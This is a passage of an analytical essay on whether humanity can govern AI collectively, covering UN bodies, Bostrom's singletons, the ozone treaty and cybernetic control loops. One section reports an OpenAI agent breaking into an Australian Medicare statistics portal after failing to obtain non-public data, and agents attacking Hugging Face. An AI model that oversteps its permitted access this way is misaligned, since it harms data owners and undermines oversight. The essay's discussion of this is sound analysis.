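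The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its Artificial Intelligence Panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The panel published a preliminary report in July, and its first full report is due in 2027. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the preliminary report found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The panel's chairs declined to recommend any policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel's members are not a demos and do not claim to be one, but they could help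 a demos judge well.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes many more people. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session in Geneva in July 2026, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. Its latest result is a summary by the two chairs. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the summary records areas of emerging agreement, such as the need to help poorer countries develop and govern AI. The Dialogue cannot regulate anything. Its next session is in New York in May 2027, and Tanner and colleagues note that it currently has no mandate to meet after that.

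The Dialogue comes closer than the panel to including everyone, but mostly through governments, which may not want what their people want. In the written submissions before the session, governments were the only kind of participant to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. These other groups chose to take part, so their answers don't measure public opinion either. A vote of governments would also give people very unequal weight. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

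A global citizens' assembly chosen by lot would not depend on governments in this way. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on the climate chose 100 people by lot from around the world, who met mostly online and sent a declaration to the UN climate summit in Glasgow. The assembly had no power to bind anyone. An assembly of that size on AI would have one member for every 80 million people, so a country of ten million would have about a 12% chance of getting any members.

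Landemore, who argued for including everyone because their views are diverse, also favours choosing representatives by lot. Culp and Sawyer report that she thinks this treats citizens equally and brings in people whom elections tend to leave out. Annabelle Lever objects that random selection may leave vulnerable minorities at greater risk from the majority than elections do. Peter Stone argues that a demos has to express a collective will, and that voting does this better than a lottery. If he is right, even a perfectly representative assembly chosen by lot would be a sample of the demos and could not decide on its behalf.

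It could still provide evidence about whether humanity is capable of becoming a demos. The organisers could ask members to rank a pause, licensed development and unrestricted development before and after their discussions, and see whether more of the rankings became single-peaked. If they did, people from very different countries would at least have come to see the question in a similar way, though this may be much easier to achieve with 100 volunteers than with eight billion people. Governments and laboratories would be free to ignore the members' recommendations.

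## Whether controlling AI requires a world government

Governments and laboratories would find it harder to ignore a global assembly if some power were ready to enforce its decisions everywhere. A pause in AI training seems to need such enforcement, so one might conclude that humanity can't control AI without a world government. This conclusion would be unwelcome, since many political philosophers who want fairer or more democratic global institutions say they don't want a world state.

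### What counts as a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a broader concept than world government. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Singletons could take very different forms:

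- A world state would be a singleton, whether it was a democratic republic or a dictatorship.
- A country or company could become one by getting so far ahead in technology that it could stop everyone else from catching up.
- A set of rules could be one even without a ruler. Bostrom imagines a moral code whose followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders, so that outsiders gain by adopting it. A network of binding treaties might work in the same way if it covered enough of what states do.
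- A superintelligent machine could be one if nobody could thwart its plans. It might enforce a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it.

All of these could solve global coordination problems. Humanity is a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent, according to the entry on singletons on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. So the sceptic who thought humanity must become an agent before it could control AI was asking for something close to a singleton.

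The argument that control requires one has two premises:

1. Humanity controls AI only if no government, company or individual can build dangerous systems against the collective decision.
2. Only a supreme body that can enforce its decisions everywhere can ensure this.
3. So humanity controls AI only if there is a singleton.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best case for the premises. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball. Building a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, governments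 could hardly have kept the secret, and sooner or later somebody would have blown up a city out of hatred, greed or curiosity.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, and they can't reliably solve global coordination problems when they think their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

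A technology can be this dangerous without being easy to use. It may give powerful states a reason to use it first, or give millions of people a reason to do slightly harmful things that add up to a disaster. Bostrom's example most relevant to the pause is a variation on the first nuclear test. Suppose physicists had calculated a 1% chance that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to be sure. The leaders of the American bomb project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they might have gone ahead because they feared that Hitler would not wait.

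Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much more effective policing and much more effective global governance. He sees limited promise in the first two as general solutions, so a general ability to survive black balls would need the other two, perhaps including real-time surveillance of everyone. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, but doesn't claim to have shown that it is true. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making such disasters more likely and warns against relying too heavily on governance, which has its own dangers.

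Even if Bostrom is right, his argument supports only the need for a capacity to prevent certain things, and leaves open who must have it. He suggests a more limited protection against engineered diseases: a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, so their customers would not need their own DNA synthesis machines. Governments could similarly let people use the most capable AI models only through a few supervised providers.

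### How reliable prevention must be

The first premise requires that nobody *can* break the collective decision, which is more than we usually require for control. A state controls its roads even though some drivers speed, and collective control is a matter of degree. But a single breach could end that control if it produced an AI system that nobody could stop.

Suppose a pause has to last twenty years, and each actor able to break it tries to do so with a fixed probability each year, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that nobody succeeds.

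| | 3 actors, each 1% a year | 1,000 actors, each 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops attempts | 55% | 14% |
| Inspectors stop 90% of attempts | 94% | 82% |

A thousand cautious actors are more dangerous than three reckless ones, and inspectors would have to stop about 97% of the thousand's attempts to make the two groups equally safe. How much enforcement a pause needs therefore depends on how many people could break it, which depends on the cost of computers and how efficiently laboratories learn to use them. A short pause is also much easier to keep than a long one. If only a few companies can train the relevant models, and the world needs two years to find a way to make them safe, fairly good prevention may be enough.

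The second premise is ambiguous. Suppose the three blocs sign a treaty on AI training that inspectors reliably enforce, but each bloc still sets its own taxes and they still quarrel over borders. Nobody can then train a forbidden model, yet there is no singleton as Bostrom defines it, because nobody controls taxes and territory for the whole world. Such a treaty may hold because no bloc would gain by leaving it. It would then not need an enforcer that could defeat a bloc trying to fight its way out, and that could therefore also dictate the bloc's taxes.

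### The Montreal Protocol

The best example is the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere. Sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer would reach the ground. In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third.

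Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone losses. Richer countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and poorer countries with low consumption got ten extra years. Governments later agreed to a nearly complete ban, which took effect in richer countries in 1996. DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits, perhaps partly because it expected to sell the substitutes.

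The treaty also barred members from buying CFCs from countries outside it, and later from selling to them. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade restrictions changed each country's incentives. In a simplified version of his argument, complying costs a country 3 a year, while losing all of its trade in the affected goods would cost it 5. If members account for a share *s* of that trade, staying out costs 5*s*, so joining is cheaper once *s* is above 60%. Beyond that point, each new member gives the remaining countries a stronger reason to join.

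From 1990 members also paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' costs of switching, which in effect reduced the 3. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the UN had ratified the protocol. Countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the substances it controls. According to the protocol's 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

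Some producers broke the ban. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although official production was close to zero. Other scientists used air samples from Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The ozone layer is recovering even though nobody had the power to overrule every government, so a global ban doesn't always require a singleton.

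### Where AI differs

Armed forces had some uses for ozone-destroying chemicals, but no government feared that a rival would use them to conquer it. Many people do believe that AI could give a rival that kind of advantage. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins," as Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) If a government values going ahead alone at 20, a trade penalty of 5 will not stop it, however many countries join.

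Verification would also be harder. CFC-11 emissions can be detected in the air, wherever the factory is. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses a great deal of electricity, but an inspector would need records from the chips or access to the building to tell whether its computers are training a forbidden model or serving customers. The files of a finished model can be sent across a border in a few hours, and counting data centres doesn't help much after that.

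There is also less time to bring AI under control. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the protocol, and another twenty-two before every country had joined. The illegal producers had been operating for about six years when scientists noticed them, and the ozone layer could still recover. A secret training run might take only months, and the damage might be irreversible.

In one respect, AI may be easier to control than CFCs. Many countries could make CFCs, whereas the most advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers, and the Dutch company ASML has been the only seller of the machines that print them. The United States already uses this dependence to restrict access to the chips. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule announced on 16 November 2026 requires licences to ship them to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil. The rule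 is meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips in data centres there, and US-headquartered companies are exempt.

Such limits can delay a rival, but they also encourage it to make its own chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was developing its own. He thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The limits are also meant to keep the United States ahead. They give one government some control over who trains AI, and would help enforce a collective decision only if that government chose to follow it.

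Mutual deterrence is another possibility. Bostrom notes that by the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Many strategists think this made a first strike less tempting, although some scholars believe that avoiding nuclear war also took a good deal of luck. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect something similar with AI. A state that seemed about to dominate the others would face sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres, and might therefore hold back. This works only if rivals can tell how close the state is to dominance and act in time. If they are unsure, they may instead have a reason to attack early. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, finds it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control of an AI a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA. If he is right, deterrence would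 have to work before anyone built such an AI.

Deterrence also prevents only what a powerful rival opposes. If the United States and China both want to keep training, neither will sabotage the other on behalf of people elsewhere who voted for a pause.

The second premise is therefore false as a general claim and unproven for AI. A treaty that combined chip limits, inspections and a share of the benefits for latecomers might hold without a singleton, provided its members feared dangerous AI more than falling behind. C might sign if the other blocs gave it access to existing AI systems, much as the ozone fund paid for new refrigerators. B would be harder to persuade because it has the laboratories.

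### What governments and companies have agreed

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they announced a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to super intelligence and the Chinese one to AI.

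InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to reveal. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, pointed out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Even a perfect channel would only carry warnings, so it couldn't stop a training run, though it could be very valuable if it kept one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

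The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue should help the two countries share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). In China's account, Xi called on both sides to ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The most specific result was the understanding on military AI, but neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Without inspections or even an agreed text, neither country could show that the other had broken the understanding. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and of working with Xi on moderate regulation. The two expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

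Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It applies to companies and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. An auditor might embarrass a company into behaving better, but the accord gives no one the power to make a company stop training, and it includes no Chinese laboratory.

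Some treaty proposals go much further. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked AI chips and verified how their owners used them. The coalition would also prohibit research that led towards superintelligence or made cheating easier to hide. If enough states joined, it could enforce a pause, which no existing arrangement can. The researchers think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that better training methods could weaken it. They concede that the political will does not yet exist. The coalition would not be a world government, and its members would have to punish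 violations themselves, which could mean war if the violator were the United States or China.

### Power without accountability

Even if the critics of treaties are right that only a singleton could maintain a pause, a singleton might not give humanity control. The dictator who owns every powerful AI system would be a singleton, and she could stop all other training, but nobody could make her do so. A superintelligent machine could also be a singleton, and it might answer to no human. A singleton also would not protect people from a mistake that they all shared. Bostrom allows for technologies so deceptive that even perfectly coordinated actors would go ahead with them, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the risks.

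Immanuel Kant thought that reason required a world republic, but he feared that a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He settled for a voluntary association of free states with no power to coerce them. He also observed that states did not want to give up their independence, which is still broadly true.

The economist Bryan Caplan developed the worry about despotism in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian states have so far had richer and freer neighbours, whose example made officials and subjects of the totalitarian states lose faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, and better surveillance might help it detect opposition before it spread. Caplan put the chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5%, rising to 25% if the number of independent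 countries fell to one and falling to 0.1% if the number did not decrease. He admitted that the figures involve guesswork, but it is plausible that the risk is higher under a single world government. Bostrom similarly argues that when a single state ruins itself, people can emigrate, copy what works elsewhere or hope that someone intervenes, and that a bad singleton would remove all of these remedies.

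Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, is more optimistic. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he argues that increasingly destructive weapons push states towards a common monopoly on legitimate force, and that people and groups keep struggling until others recognise them as equals. A world despotism would be unstable because its subjects would resist being denied this recognition. Only a world state that recognised everyone could last. Wendt adds that countries without a common government already hold a kind of arbitrary power, since they can kill foreigners without answering to them.

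This reply depends on resistance being effective. Resistance has usually worked in the long run, partly because rulers needed their subjects to work and fight. If AI systems did both, people could demand recognition for centuries without getting it. Wendt may be right that despotism has been unstable, but AI, which makes a world state seem necessary, could also remove the reason for that instability.

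In *The Universal Republic*, Koenig-Archibugi (2024) tests the pessimists' assumptions against data. His universal republic is a federal state that leaves most decisions to national and local governments, holds free elections and is open to all democratic populations. He built statistical models of how long democracy has survived in most of the world's countries over 120 years, given their economies, cultures and geography. He then used the models to estimate how long democracy would last in a hypothetical state with the characteristics of the whole world. He concludes from these estimates, surveys and other evidence that a universal republic is achievable and able to last, though he does not estimate how likely it is to come about.

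This is better evidence than quoting Kant, who could not have known how large and varied democracies would become. The models can help us judge whether poverty or ethnic division tends to destroy democracy, and perhaps whether a world as poor and divided as today's could sustain one. But every country in the data had other countries around it, so the models give no direct evidence about a democracy with no outside world, which is the condition that worries Caplan. None of those countries had an army or police force that could do without people, either.

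A federal constitution might partly make up for a world state's lack of neighbours. If national governments kept their own police, courts and perhaps armies, as Wendt thinks a world state could allow, they could shelter dissidents and oppose a federal government that refused to hold elections. But they could also shelter a laboratory training a forbidden model. Giving the world state more power to stop any member from doing this would make it harder for the members to stop the world state.

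## Society as a system that steers itself

Societies already correct many of their mistakes without a central authority such as a world state. When a town runs short of bread, the price rises and bakers bake more to earn the extra money, which ends the shortage even if no baker is trying to end it. If societies could deal with AI in a similar way, humanity might have some control over it without first becoming an agent.

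The bakers respond to *feedback*, information about the results of earlier actions. *Negative feedback* prompts actions that reduce a departure from some condition. *Positive feedback* prompts actions that increase the departure, as when people rush to withdraw their money from a bank because others are doing so.

### Loops and variety

A *control loop* is a repeated cycle of sensing a situation, deciding what to do and intervening. For example, a thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off. Its next measurement includes the effect of its last action, so it can compensate for an open window even if its designer never thought of one.

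A loop may still fail because it has too few responses. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, examined this problem in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. According to the *law of requisite variety* in his book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a regulator needs a range of responses that matches the range of disturbances it must counter.

Suppose an office has to deal with six kinds of AI failure and can order a repair, restrict who may use a system, or fine the company. Suppose also that each of these three responses gives an acceptable result for at most one kind of failure. The office can then deal with at most three kinds. More generally, if no response turns two different disturbances into the same result, *D* disturbances and *R* responses lead to at least *D*/*R* different results. Here the minimum is 6/3 = 2, so the office can't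 always get the one result it wants. It would need six responses for that.

This is a strong assumption, because some responses work against many disturbances. Switching off an AI system stops most kinds of damage it might be doing. But it also stops anything useful the system does, so an office that has to keep hospitals running can't respond to every failure that way. Timing also matters. Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would be useless, however powerful the heating.

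### Government as steering

The political scientist Karl Deutsch applied these ideas to the state in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). He wanted to study government less as a matter of power and more as a matter of steering, which is what the Greek root of the word means. A government pursues a moving target, and Deutsch thought its success depended on four quantities:

- *Load* is how far and how fast the target moves relative to the government.
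- *Lag* is the time between receiving information about the target and acting on it.
- *Gain* is how much the government changes its behaviour in response.
- *Lead* is how far ahead of its latest information the government can accurately predict.

More load or lag makes success less likely, and more lead makes it more likely. More gain helps only up to a point. For example, suppose the three blocs have adopted licensed development and want the world to do 100 units of AI training a year, but it has done 110 for two years running. Each year they adjust the licences by the full error in their latest figures. If the figures are current, training falls to 100 and stays there. If the figures are a year old, training repeats the cycle 110, 110, 100, 90, 90, 100 indefinitely, because the blocs keep cutting after the excess has gone.

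If the blocs corrected only half the reported error each year, training would go 110, 110, 105, 100, 97.5, 97.5, 98.75 and gradually settle at 100. The excess would last a year longer, which could do serious harm if the excess was dangerous. With enough lead, the blocs could work out this year's figure from last year's and correct the whole error at once.

### Four requirements for control

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but somebody else chose 20. Chin and colleagues therefore treat it as a tool of whoever set it. Besides reliable success, they require that the goals be within reach and that they would not come about anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting the sun to come up. On their account, control has four requirements:

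1. Whoever is in control can set goals and replace them when they fail or no longer serve their purpose.
2. There is a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
3. The loop has requisite variety. What counts is *effective* variety, the responses it will actually use, which may be fewer than those it has.
4. The goals of any subsystems are sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. A delivery company doesn't need its drivers to care about its profits, but it does need them to want to deliver the parcels.

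The third and fourth requirements can conflict. If the company prescribes every turn, its drivers follow instructions but can't get around a closed road.

Humanity does badly on this list. Chin and colleagues point out that nobody has authority over all of it, that it has never stated its objectives, and that nobody designed a control loop for it. Its aims emerge from what billions of people and many institutions do. Yet they think it sometimes behaves like a single entity. Their example of a working loop is the ozone treaty, where people sensed the damage, decided on a ban and carried it out. They also think the United Nations can be said to have acted for humanity when it adopted its development goals.

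Loops of this kind are easier to find if we can infer a group's goals from its behaviour, as Chin and colleagues sometimes do. They attribute to the field of mathematics the goal of discovering mathematical truths, although nobody ever set that goal. This seems harmless for mathematics, but by the same method we could attribute to humanity the goal of warming the climate, because human activity has consistently warmed it. The ozone case is more convincing because governments stated the goal before they achieved it.

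### An AI agent and an Australian health portal

A breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows how such a loop can work for AI. In an internal test, OpenAI asked an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

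Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that a minister released in November to reconstruct the response. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
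| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |
| The government accepts a review's recommendations | 10 November | 144 |
| Earliest date for the planned law | 1 January 2027 | 196 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its agents' past behaviour. It began the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The company's email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. Services Australia also had a security centre that operated around the clock, so in Chin and colleagues' terms, the agency had more variety than it used.

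At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more before telling anyone, but he now thought it better to give notice even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government could act on the breach only because the company whose agent caused it chose to report it.

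The government's own lag, in Deutsch's sense, began when the email arrived and lasted less than six days. If officials had acted at once, the portal would still have stayed online for 83 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has said that AI companies will have to report such incidents, and that a new regulator will be able to impose large penalties (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). If a law had given OpenAI three days from 12 August to report, the portal might have gone offline 26 days sooner. But a duty to report only helps once someone has noticed the incident, and 54 of the 88 days passed before OpenAI's records show that it knew.

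Albanese had promised in September that investigators would also examine why government systems missed the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. The government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so people outside government can't easily tell whether the government has found out why its systems missed the breach.

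These delays matter more because AI is changing quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, almost exactly as long as the portal stayed online after the breach. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a slower doubling time of 4.2 months, at an 80% success rate. If either trend continued, by the earliest date for the Australian law this length could grow to roughly 3 to 4.5 times what it was at the time of the breach.

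The estimates concern the length of tasks, and Kwon said this breach was "not super-sophisticated", so we shouldn't conclude that breaches will become three or four times as common or as harmful. But if a government takes six months to learn from each incident, companies may already have replaced the systems involved. The government would need more lead, perhaps by testing models before their release, as the planned regulator is meant to do.

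### More than institutions can process

Staff took a day and a half to see the Medicare email, even though it was a single message. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft led from the University of Toronto, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues worry about what happens when AI multiplies such messages. Drawing on Deutsch, they treat an institution as a loop with three stages. Citizens send it demands and information (*input*), it turns these into decisions (*processing*), and it explains the results so that people can respond (*feedback*).

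Institutions have always relied on the effort of writing a complaint or filing an appeal to limit their input to what staff can read. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from election work to finding documents. They did this without advanced AI, which can now produce thousands of different, plausible requests with almost no effort. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) reports that AI-generated comments are already flooding American agencies when they consult the public on new rules.

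Even a small excess of submissions can create a long backlog. An office that can read 100 a week and receives 110 will have 520 unread after a year, so a new submission will wait more than five weeks. The office could use AI to filter submissions, but filters make mistakes. Suppose it receives 1,000 comments from citizens and 99,000 from a campaign's software, and the filter removes 95% of the software's comments and 5% of the citizens'. Only 950 of the remaining 5,900 comments, or 16%, come from citizens. A stricter filter that removed 99% of the software's comments and 10% of the citizens' would raise that share to 48%, but would remove twice as many citizens' comments. Many citizens also use AI to help them write, so the distinction between citizens' and software's comments is unclear in practice.

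Agencies may respond by charging fees or making their forms more complicated, which favours people with money and lawyers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prefer to change how people take part. For instance, citizens could vote on short statements instead of sending in essays, or agencies could consult a panel chosen by lot. Both would require a reliable way to check that each participant is a real person.

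AI can also weaken processing and feedback. An automated system may make millions of decisions, far too many for appeals and audits designed for human officials, and its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced them. This makes it harder for people to tell what went wrong or what to ask for next. These problems can arise even if every AI system does what its user wants. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, an earlier draft) describes the result as a decoupling between what a society wants and what its institutions produce, even though the institutions keep working.

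The paper gives good reasons to expect overload, but some of its examples predate advanced AI, and it doesn't measure how much AI has worsened the problem. AI might also help institutions cope, for example by translating complaints or picking out urgent emails.

Feedback can also amplify errors. AI companies train new models partly on what people write, and people increasingly write what earlier models have told them. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models this process mathematically and finds that small errors grow if the feedback is strong enough, even when nobody is malicious or irrational. A simpler calculation shows why the strength matters. If each round of training and discussion leaves 90% of an error in place, about a third of it remains after ten rounds, but if each round increases the error by 10%, it becomes 2.6 times as large.

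### Luhmann's objection

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann doubted that anyone could steer a society, even with excellent information. He argued in *Ecological Communication* (1986) and elsewhere that modern society consists of systems such as the economy, law, science and politics, and has no centre or top. On his view, each system deals only with its own kind of question and can steer only itself. The question in the economy is whether someone pays, in law whether an act is legal, and in science whether a claim is true. Politics is just one of these systems. It can produce a law against dangerous AI training, but in the economy that law counts only as a cost, and companies may respond by moving abroad or raising prices.

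If Luhmann was right, Deutsch's picture of a government at the helm is misleading, because the helm is connected only to politics. In a recent paper, Watson and Brezovec draw on this tradition to argue that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system, never control it. Chin and colleagues reply that Watson and Brezovec's alternative to control, which includes observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, is very close to their own notion of control. That is a good reply if perturbations have reliable effects, but Luhmann argued that they often don't.

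Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who debated Luhmann in the late 1980s, gave a more direct answer. He argued that people and organisations act, rather than systems such as "the economy", and that they can deal with several kinds of question at once. A company, for example, has lawyers and engineers as well as accountants. Whether a government can influence a company depends on the institutions and interests involved, so we have to find out case by case. His colleague Renate Mayntz attributed many policy failures to organised groups strong enough to resist, but noted that such groups can also negotiate and commit their members to an agreement. Scharpf added that people negotiate more seriously when the state could otherwise impose a solution.

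The Australian case gives Scharpf some support. Kwon travelled from the United States to answer questions, and both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic said they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches, though legislation already looked likely by then. Kwon also said that OpenAI had substantially increased the share of its computing power devoted to making its models behave as intended. It is unclear how much governments contributed to this, since customers and investors dislike rogue agents too. Luhmann could say the company was protecting its revenue. But if a government can reliably get companies to behave differently by making it expensive not to, it has a useful kind of control, whatever the companies' reasons.

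### Whose goals a stable society serves

A society can correct itself very well and still stay in a condition that nobody wants. In the invented economy of ten firms, each firm had lost 3 million by the time all ten had replaced their staff with AI. If one owner then rehires her employees, she loses her 5 million in savings and recovers only 0.8 million in sales. That leaves her 4.2 million worse off, so she soon dismisses them again. This negative feedback keeps the economy in a condition that is worse for everyone than the one before AI.

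In other cases the feedback serves someone other than the public. A police state has a working control loop if informers report dissent, officials decide whom to arrest, and arrests keep dissent low. Its rulers may be better informed about their subjects than many democratic governments are about their voters. Requisite variety doesn't help the subjects either, because a ruler with more possible responses can suppress more kinds of protest.

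There are two objections to solving the problem by agreeing on one goal for society and having AI systems steer towards it. First, it relies on a single measure of success, which *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as a gross oversimplification for social systems. The paper argues that letting several approaches develop side by side can sometimes work better. Second, someone would have to choose the measure, which raises all the difficulties about voting again.

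A public that controls its society must therefore be able to change the goals as well as correct departures from them. Chin and colleagues think humanity should change its goals slowly, and that the slowness of bodies such as the United Nations may be an advantage. A slow decision helps only if the options remain open in the meantime. This is compatible with wanting short lags elsewhere, because a society can report breaches within days and still take years to decide what it wants from AI.

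Deutsch saw that some people can avoid this kind of correction. He described power, in one sense, as "the ability to afford not to learn". The dictator with obedient AI systems could go without learning almost indefinitely, because she wouldn't have to change her mind if people refused to work. Elected governments usually have to learn, but they may learn the wrong thing if they hear only about breaches and costs. With a perfect control loop, Australian officials would have known about the agent within hours, but they would still have needed another way to find out how much Australians would give up to prevent the next breach.

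## Policy that follows what people want

The Australian government could ask people how much they would give up to prevent another breach, but their answers would matter only if they affected policy. *Responsiveness* is the degree to which policy would change if what people want changed. It is less demanding than collective control, because people don't have to decide anything together and humanity doesn't have to be an agent.

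### Agreement and responsiveness

In *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, Ingham (2013) compares citizens to a passenger in a taxi. The driver steers, but the passenger controls where they go in the sense that he would take her to any destination within reach if she wanted to go there. If she wants to go to the airport and they arrive there, this doesn't show that she was in control, because the driver may have been going there anyway.

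Policy can likewise agree with public opinion without responding to it. For example, most people might want AI training to require a licence, and a government might introduce licensing because the largest laboratories want to keep out smaller rivals. People would then get the policy they want, but they would have got it even if they had wanted something else.

Elections do not guarantee responsiveness either. Ingham imagines a country in which anyone may stand for office but only members of a privileged class do. They all favour the same policies, which most other people dislike. Voters can replace any official, but only with someone who agrees with her. A milder version of this problem could arise with AI if every party with a chance of winning thought its country had to keep up with a rival in developing it.

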